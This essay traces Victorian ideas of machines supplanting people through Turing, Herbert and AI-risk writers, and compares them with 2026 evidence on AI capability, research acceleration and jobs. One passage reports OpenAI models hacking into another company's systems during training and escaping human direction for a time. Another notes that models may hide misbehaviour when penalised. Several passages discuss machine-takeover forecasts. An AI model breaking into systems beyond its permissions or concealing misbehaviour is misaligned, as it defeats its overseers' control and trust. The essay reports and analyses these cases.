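| The second Erewhonian and Eliot: human bodies will decay | Weakness that children inherit | No good evidence |

### How fast machines improve

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months,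 for the period since 2023.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, almost exactly the rate at which Etzler expected his machines to multiply. His machines would have run short of iron, but nobody knows what will slow this trend, or when.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

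Models do worse on the work that people actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 23 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. That implies a time horizon of roughly two or three hours, far short of 27. Using a stricter standard of reliability, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

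This is a serious objection to reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will become superhuman. It doesn't affect Butler's claim, which was only that machines improve much faster than animals and plants. Even on OpenAI's real tasks, the success rate doubled in seven months.

### Machines that build machines

AI now writes much of the software that AI companies use. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Engineers still had to approve the code. In September, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that, by Anthropic's own count, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year.

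Whether this speeds up AI itself is a separate question, which the *Primitive Expounder* joked about in 1847. METR sent researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times and says they attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

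People still provide most of the direction for AI agents. Since March, Anthropic's agents have worked more hours than its staff, but they spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer them, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026). OpenAI's specialists told the company that the main ideas behind its newest models still came mostly from people, although the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions that one of them credited an agent with important ideas.

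An earlier METR experiment suggests how hard the remaining part is. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by early 2026 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR let six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, and that the apparent gains of two others were random noise. A human contributor needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. The six models are already a generation old, so the result reflects AI in the first half of 2026 and may understate what it can do now.

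The hardware still depends on human labour. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, and the machines that print its finest circuits contain over 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. Other people build the power stations, lay the cables and replace failed servers. Butler's professor said that machines breed as a society, with people helping them reproduce as bees help clover, and this describes the chip industry well. Nobody has built the machine that Eliot and Marshall imagined, which finds its own materials or fuel without human help.

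Software comes closer to reproducing itself. Like the watch Paley imagined, a program can make an exact copy of itself, often in seconds, and computer viruses have done so since the 1980s. But each copy still needs a computer built by people to run on.

### Could people still give them up?

The professor tested human dependence on machines by imagining that they all vanished at once. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers failed, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A single mistake disabled all these machines together, as Grove's infection did in his novel. Engineers repaired most of them within days.

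The professor was right that a population which has grown with its machines cannot safely give them up, and this was his best point. The world had about 1.3 billion people in 1872 and now has more than 8 billion, whose food depends on tractors, pumps, fertiliser plants and lorries, and increasingly on the computers that schedule them. Giving up machinery in general would kill far more people now than it would have then.

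AI is too new for the same to be true of it. Most businesses managed without chatbots in 2022 and could do so again, though with some difficulty. The heaviest users would already find it much harder. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. But these researchers are not typical users, and the trade was hypothetical.

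A company that stops training beginners makes its dependence on AI harder to reverse. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic dropped from 27 to 9 per cent. If other firms do the same for twenty years, few people may be left who learned to write or check software without AI, just as the mills eventually had nobody who could wind thread by hand.

People may be able to stop machines even when they would find it hard to give them up. In 2026 OpenAI found that some of its models had hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during training. The models had escaped human direction for a time, which no steam engine of the 1860s could have done. OpenAI then paused some of the training, so it had not permanently lost control of them.

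Stopping a whole industry is harder. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Other company leaders also talked about slowing down but disagreed about how to do it, and President Trump dismissed the danger as "a hoax". In October Anthropic was still moving at about twice its earlier speed. Butler's professor would have expected this, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. But an agreement among governments could still change this, so Butler's claim that machines will rule remains open.

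Adams was thinking of weapons when he wrote that humanity might blow up the world. States now hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, enough to kill a large part of humanity, though not to destroy the planet. Because people decide whether to launch them, these warheads match his fear of explosives much better than his fear of engines beyond human control.

### Which jobs go first

Eliot's Theophrastus expected machines to take over the humbler kinds of work first. For most of the next century he was roughly right. About half of American workers were on farms in 1880, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. Machines also took over much of the digging, lifting and carrying elsewhere.

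AI seems to be affecting desk workers first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare jobs that AI can do much of ("exposed" jobs) with jobs that it cannot. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). There is no such gap among older workers, and employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them.

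The losses are concentrated in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while those that rely on knowledge picked up through practice have added experienced workers. Theophrastus's example machines fit this pattern better than his theory does.

AI may not be the cause. In response to an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation for the figures. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before many people used AI.

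Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, where it should have fallen less if AI were the main cause.

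Theophrastus next predicted that the human population would shrink once machines depended less on people. So far it has grown, about sixfold since 1879. Birth rates in more than half of the world's countries are now too low to replace the population, but in many of them births fell while nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. The decline would support his prediction only if researchers showed that people had fewer children because machines had taken their work.

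### Lovelace on music and originality

Lovelace was right that a machine could compose, but she expected people to express the rules of harmony for it, whereas today's programs learn patterns from existing recordings. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. These tracks make up only 1 to 3 per cent of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent.

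Ada Lovelace's denial that the engine could originate anything faced its hardest test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent specialists confirmed the next day that it is correct.

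Alpöge chose the problem and steered Claude towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. In a note quoted by International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits it with a technical idea about how long to make one chain of constructions in the argument. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he does not yet understand all of the proof.

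This refutes the popular version of Lovelace's remark, that computers can do only what people tell them to do. Alpöge could not have told Claude the steps of an argument he does not fully understand.

Lovelace's own words are harder to refute. She wrote that one particular engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She must have meant that people could specify the procedure, because the remark would set no limit if knowing how to order something only meant being able to ask for it. Alpöge asked Claude for a proof and got one, but nobody could have specified the procedure. Anthropic specified how to train Claude, and Claude's methods came out of the training. If Turing was right about the Analytical Engine, it could in principle have run Claude, so her denial was too strong even for that machine. The denial was still a fair description of any program that somebody could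 have written for the engine in 1843.

Another possible objection, that the proof is not original because it only rearranges human ideas, would apply to most human proofs too. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's proof of a weaker result in October used many things that people had already "toyed with". At first glance, he found the new proof completely different. Mathematicians will need months to say how new its ideas are.

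Peirce's version of the objection has held up better than Lovelace's. He wrote that a machine "cannot find its own problems", and Riemann had set this problem 167 years earlier. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires deciding what is worth testing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the results useful, though METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks and the previous year's models "clearly below the bar". OpenAI's researchers also think they are better than their agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them doubted this would last.

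### Whether anything is felt

Experts disagree about machine consciousness as widely as Butler's professor and his critics did. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would rule out any ordinary computer. In the same year Kyle Fish, who studies the welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, told the *New York Times* that he saw about a 15 per cent chance that some existing system was conscious. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median estimates were 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100.

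These numbers measure opinion, and nobody has a test that could show who is right. Chatbots make the question harder to settle, because they learned from human writing and can describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any. The professor said only that a lack of consciousness now was "no security" against its appearing later, and nothing since has proved him wrong. Eliot's idea that unconscious machines could do delicate mental work looks more plausible than it did in 1879, since many people who use AI for such work think it feels nothing, though they could be mistaken.

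### Weaker bodies and tame people

People have not grown pale and pulpy. Life expectancy in England has risen from the low forties in the 1870s to about 81, and European men are some 11 centimetres taller. Machines may well have made many people less fit, and the World Health Organization found that 31 per cent of adults got too little exercise in 2022. But children do not inherit weakness caused by lack of exercise. The second Erewhonian's theory would be supported only if children who ate and exercised as their great-grandparents did were still weaker than them because of genetic differences.

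In 1863 Butler pictured people as the well-kept animals of machines. A farmer decides, for his own purposes, where his animals live, which of them breed and when they die. Evidence that machines had put people in that position would be machines making such decisions for ends that no person had chosen, with nobody able to overrule them. Comfort, or hours spent looking at a screen, would not be enough. Dating apps already influence which partners millions of people meet, but companies decide what the apps are for and users can delete them.

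Domestication also changes animals' bodies and temperaments, and only about six human generations have passed since Butler's letter. Six generations can be enough under extreme selection, but neither humans nor machines have imposed such selection on people. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, foxes became markedly tamer within about six generations because the breeders let only the tamest few breed.

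## Whether later writers inherited the arguments, and what their age proves

Butler's picture of people as the machines' horses and dogs circulated online again in January 2025. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy posted the 1863 letter, commenting that "the question of pausing or stopping AI is over 161 years old", and TechSpot presented it as a remarkable prophecy. Some people treat the age of such a warning as a reason to believe it, and others as a reason to dismiss it. Either way, it matters whether later writers developed the argument independently or got it from Butler.

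A resemblance between two texts can't settle whether the later writer inherited an argument from the earlier one. The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) have become little more than brains that put on different machines as they need them. *Babbage Meets Darwin* compares them with Butler's idea that machines might leave the human body rudimentary. But Wells had studied biology under T. H. Huxley, so he could have reached the idea from Darwin's theory without reading *Erewhon*. The evidence is better if the later writer names the earlier text, or if somebody who knew him recorded that he had read it.

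### Two readers of *Erewhon*

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. One of the main characters is a "swaddled lump of flesh" with a face "as white as a fungus". The Machine has no mind or desires, but people worship it, and nobody understands the whole of it any longer. A reader on the story's LibraryThing page quotes the line "progress had come to mean the progress of the Machine". When the Machine's repair system itself needs repair, everything stops and the people die.

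Forster's "The Machine Stops" depicts gradual disempowerment, and it takes the dependence that worried Butler's professor much further. Forster acknowledged a general debt to Butler in "A Book That Influenced Me", an essay on *Erewhon* collected in 1951. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, both Butler's ideas and his technique influenced him. But *The Butlerian Future* (2017) quotes Forster as calling this story "a counter-blast to one of the early heavens of H.G. Wells". Butler certainly influenced Forster and probably influenced the story, though his influence on the story is partly a guess. The fungus-white face in the story doesn't help establish that influence, because George Eliot's last people are pale and pulpy too.

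*Erewhon*'s influence on Alan Turing is easier to establish. His mother recalled that he was especially fond of the novel in his youth, and thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. His 1950 paper, which answers Lovelace, lists the professor's treatise among its references. Turing also named the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that if machines could learn to think, they would soon be far more capable than people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for how this might happen.

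Turing adopted Butler's conclusion but not his reasoning. The professor in *Erewhon* expects machines to gain ground because competing owners keep buying them, whereas Turing expected them to do so by thinking better than people. When Turing cited the novel on machines taking control, he must have meant the professor's forecast, because people in *Erewhon* destroy the machines before that happens. He was probably also teasing his audience a little when he said that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. A friend from Cambridge remembered that Turing often mixed joking with seriousness.

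### Which Butler gave the Butlerian Jihad its name?

In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), humanity has no computers because a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed them thousands of years earlier. According to the novel's glossary entry, reprinted in Sci Phi Journal, the revolt lasted 93 years and left behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." In both *Dune* and Butler's book, people wiped out their machines long before the story begins, and the ban still holds.

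Many writers say that Herbert named the revolt after Samuel Butler, but they differ in how sure they are. Plough and Sci Phi Journal state it as fact. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reports it as something people think, and TechSpot calls it a possibility. Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad* also treats the allusion as a guess, and explains that within the fiction the name comes from the revolt's instigator, Jehanne Butler, whom the later prequels call Serena.

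A 2014 blog post, *Rage against the machine*, says instead that Herbert borrowed the name of his friend Frank Butler, who helped start a campaign against a Seattle freeway. The blogger admits finding no support for the campaign story except a Wikipedia reference to a newspaper article from 2000. The dates also fit the story poorly, because planners proposed the freeway in 1960 and the city dropped it in 1970. Frank Butler would have had to become known as a protester in the first few years, when Herbert was working for a newspaper in San Francisco. Samuel Butler seems the more likely source, but nobody appears to have found a statement by Herbert confirming this.

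Even if Herbert had *Erewhon* in mind, his worry was different. *Dune notes*, a commented collection of passages from the novels, argues that the Jihad was not a war against murderous robots. One character explains that people "turned their thinking over to machines" hoping to become free, but this only let other men with machines enslave them. Carlyle had complained about the first half of that, and Marx about the second. A later novel does include a vision of machines hunting down the last humans. But Herbert wrote "It ain't gonna happen" in a 1980 guide to home computers, making fun of the idea that computer intelligence would one day win out over human intelligence.

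### How AI safety acquired an ancestor

The historian George Dyson openly takes the title and starting point of *Darwin among the Machines* (1997) from Butler. He extends the letter's argument to computer networks, and says he is on the side of nature but suspects nature is on the side of the machines. Dyson also helped keep the letter in circulation. One technology blogger who reprinted it had known it for years mainly from Dyson's quotations.

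Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of ideas about AI risk, posted under the name lukeprog, begins with Butler's letter. The next entry is Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, about robots that destroy humanity, so the timeline omits Eliot, Marshall and Grove. The entry for 1951 quotes Turing's talk but stops at the words "take control", just before Turing names *Erewhon*. Anyone who counts the entries will therefore think Butler and Turing had the same idea independently.

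One commenter told Muehlhauser that the timeline was probably not worth his time, because knowing who first had an idea would not help anyone decide what to do. Muehlhauser answered that the history could show, among other things, how often people reach such conclusions independently. This is a good reason to study the history, but showing independence requires tracking who had read whom. He also said he had hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but had not. That suggests that the researchers of 2012 already had their arguments when they began looking for earlier versions of them.

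Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, discusses Turing's warning together with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Russell's case rests mostly on a different danger, that a machine will efficiently pursue an objective its makers specified badly, which he draws from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning. Butler is part of the history in the book, but Russell's main argument does not depend on him.

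The Marginalian (2022) had already retold the letter more than two years before Wildeford posted it. The new attention brought some confusion about what Butler had written. Pessimists Archive says he thought humanity's successors would be "hostile creatures". Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, which reposts an Ars Technica story, quotes the passage that contradicts this, where Butler expects that "the machines will treat us kindly".

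Some of the best Victorian arguments apparently did not influence later writers. Marshall's design for a learning machine was not published until 1994, long after other people had invented machine learning without it. Henry Adams's letter was not published until 1920. Few people read Grove's novels, and no later writer on AI is known to have used them. Eliot's essay closely resembles what Good and Bostrom wrote about a world without consciousness, but there is no known evidence that either had it in mind. Good had worked with Turing during the war and could have learned of Butler's idea through him, but he would not have needed it to see that a machine able to design machines might design a better one.

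| Later work | Link to Butler | What it shares with him |
|---|---|---|
| Forster, 1909 | Acknowledged in general, not for this story | Dependence on machines |
| Turing, 1951 | Names *Erewhon* | The forecast that machines take control |
| Herbert, 1965 | Probable but unconfirmed | An old war that ended in a ban |
| Good, 1959 and 1965 | None known | Machines that surpass people |
| Dyson, 1997 | Takes the letter's title | Machines as an evolving kingdom |
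| lukeprog, 2012 | Quotes the letter | A place in the history |
| Russell, 2019 | Discusses *Erewhon* | A place in the history |
| Lo and Zhao, 2026 | Quote Butler | A claim to test |

### Counting the same witness twice

Whether later writers inherited the arguments matters because several people who reach a conclusion independently are better evidence for it than one person whom the others repeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thoughtful person has a 60 per cent chance of concluding that machines will take control if they will, and a 20 per cent chance if they won't. Someone who starts out thinking a machine takeover 10 per cent likely should raise that to 25 per cent after hearing one such person predict it, and to 75 per cent after hearing three who reached the conclusion independently. If the second and third merely copied the first, the estimate should stay at 25 per cent.

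Biologists once made this mistake about human chromosomes. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that a human cell has 48, and for some thirty years other researchers reported the same number. Their reports looked like independent confirmations, but the researchers were finding the number they had learned to expect. A group in Sweden even put its study aside because it could find only 46. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used a better method and showed that 46 was right.

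Butler and Turing should therefore count as weaker evidence than two independent forecasts. Turing's agreement still adds some support, because he understood computers far better than Butler could have and might have rejected the forecast if he had seen a flaw in it. But people who post Butler's letter because it matches what they already think about AI add no further support.

The Victorians are a better case of people reaching the idea independently. Adams wrote to his brother fourteen months before Butler's letter appeared, and neither man could have seen what the other had written. Marshall, who had been reading Babbage and the psychologists, probably knew nothing of Butler either. But they all lived among steam engines, and Butler, Marshall and Eliot had all absorbed the new theory of evolution. Someone familiar with both could easily imagine machines that evolve. That several people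 did so shows that the idea was easy to reach, but it could still be wrong.

People also choose which old texts to pass on. In 1865 Butler published a reply to his own letter, arguing that machines are only extra limbs, but TechSpot's account of the letter doesn't mention the reply. If AI turns out to be an obedient tool, people will probably call the reply prophetic too.

### Can a fear older than computers rest on facts about computers?

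In an online debate about Eliot's essay, one participant used its age to argue against people who think an AI catastrophe is more likely than not. This critic granted that AI might be dangerous, but argued that if someone could set out the core of these people's case in 1879, the technical details of modern AI cannot be what convinces them. Their belief must have a more general source, and the critic suggested that it might be a feeling that artificial life is bad by default and biological life good.

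Other participants replied that a simple argument can justify some concern, which technical facts can then raise or lower. One of them thought that reasoning available in the nineteenth century could sensibly raise a person's estimate of the risk above 5 per cent, but not above 50. The same participant pointed out that the critic's argument could also be used against people who now consider AI a controllable tool, since Trost calls machines our slaves and limbs in Eliot's essay. It would be unfair to tell all of them that they are only repeating a Victorian prejudice.

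Climate science provides a test of the critic's inference. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. He had no computer, no satellites, and only rough measurements of how the gas absorbs heat. His figure was roughly twice the best current estimate of about 3 degrees, but he was right about the direction and the cause. Nobody thinks the age of his argument shows that today's climate models express old feelings about coal. His timing was much less accurate. He thought a doubling would take thousands of years at the rate people burned coal in 1896, but the concentration has already risen by more than 40 per cent since then.

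An argument can be sound before anyone knows the details, and later research can rest on those details even though the conclusion is old. Butler's argument was still weaker than Arrhenius's. Arrhenius had measurements and a physical theory that produced a number, which other scientists could check and correct. Butler had some well-chosen examples and an analogy, and nobody could have calculated anything from them.

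The critic's guess about motives fits only some of the Victorians. Butler's professor recoils from the thought of nonhuman successors. But Butler wrote in his 1863 letter that machines would be better than people, and Marshall showed no sign of alarm when he described machines that copy themselves.

Some present arguments also have no Victorian version. Researchers learned from experiments that AI models may hide misbehaviour when training penalises it, which they could not have learned from a feeling about artificial life. The critic has a stronger point against someone who argues only that cleverer beings tend to displace less clever ones. That argument may be right, but it is general, and adding technical detail does not make it more secure.

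### False alarms, and alarms without a date

Another objection is based on the *Primitive Expounder*'s 1847 joke about calculators that would outgrow the human mind. If people already expected this then, and generations passed without it happening, the same expectation should carry less weight today.

In October 1903 the *New York Times* reasoned this way about flying. Samuel Langley's flying machine had just fallen into the Potomac, after a century of other failures, and the paper supposed that a working one might be one million to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Most earlier machines had failed because their engines were too heavy or because nobody could steer them, and the Wrights had solved both problems.

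Past failures are evidence against a new attempt only to the extent that their causes remain. The calculator of 1847 could not examine its own defects. AI agents now write and correct much of the software their makers use, so the disappointment of 1847 is poor evidence about 2026.

The Victorians also raised fewer false alarms than the objection assumes. A warning is a false alarm only if it wrongly claims that the danger has arrived or gives a date that passes without incident. Grove's novel gave a date for its revolt, but Butler and Eliot gave none, so their warnings should not be counted as failures.

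That is little reason to believe a claim, however. For centuries alchemists believed that some recipe would turn lead into gold. They set no deadline, so no missed deadline could refute them, but they were wrong. Chemists eventually established that chemical reactions do not change one element into another, so no such recipe could have worked. Judging an undated claim requires examining the process that is supposed to make it come true. For Butler this process is competition among the people who buy machines, and for Turing it is learning by machines.

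The years without a machine takeover are some evidence against one, and how strong that evidence is depends on how soon a person expected it. In another BBC talk of 1951, Turing said that if machines ever superseded people in intelligence, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. Suppose two of his listeners each thought there was an even chance that machines would one day take control, but one spread that chance evenly over the next thousand years and the other over the next hundred. After seventy-five years without a takeover, the first listener should have gone from 50 per cent to about 48, and the second from 50 to 20, on that evidence alone. Neither figure accounts for what has happened to computers since 1951, which should change both listeners' estimates much more than the wait has.
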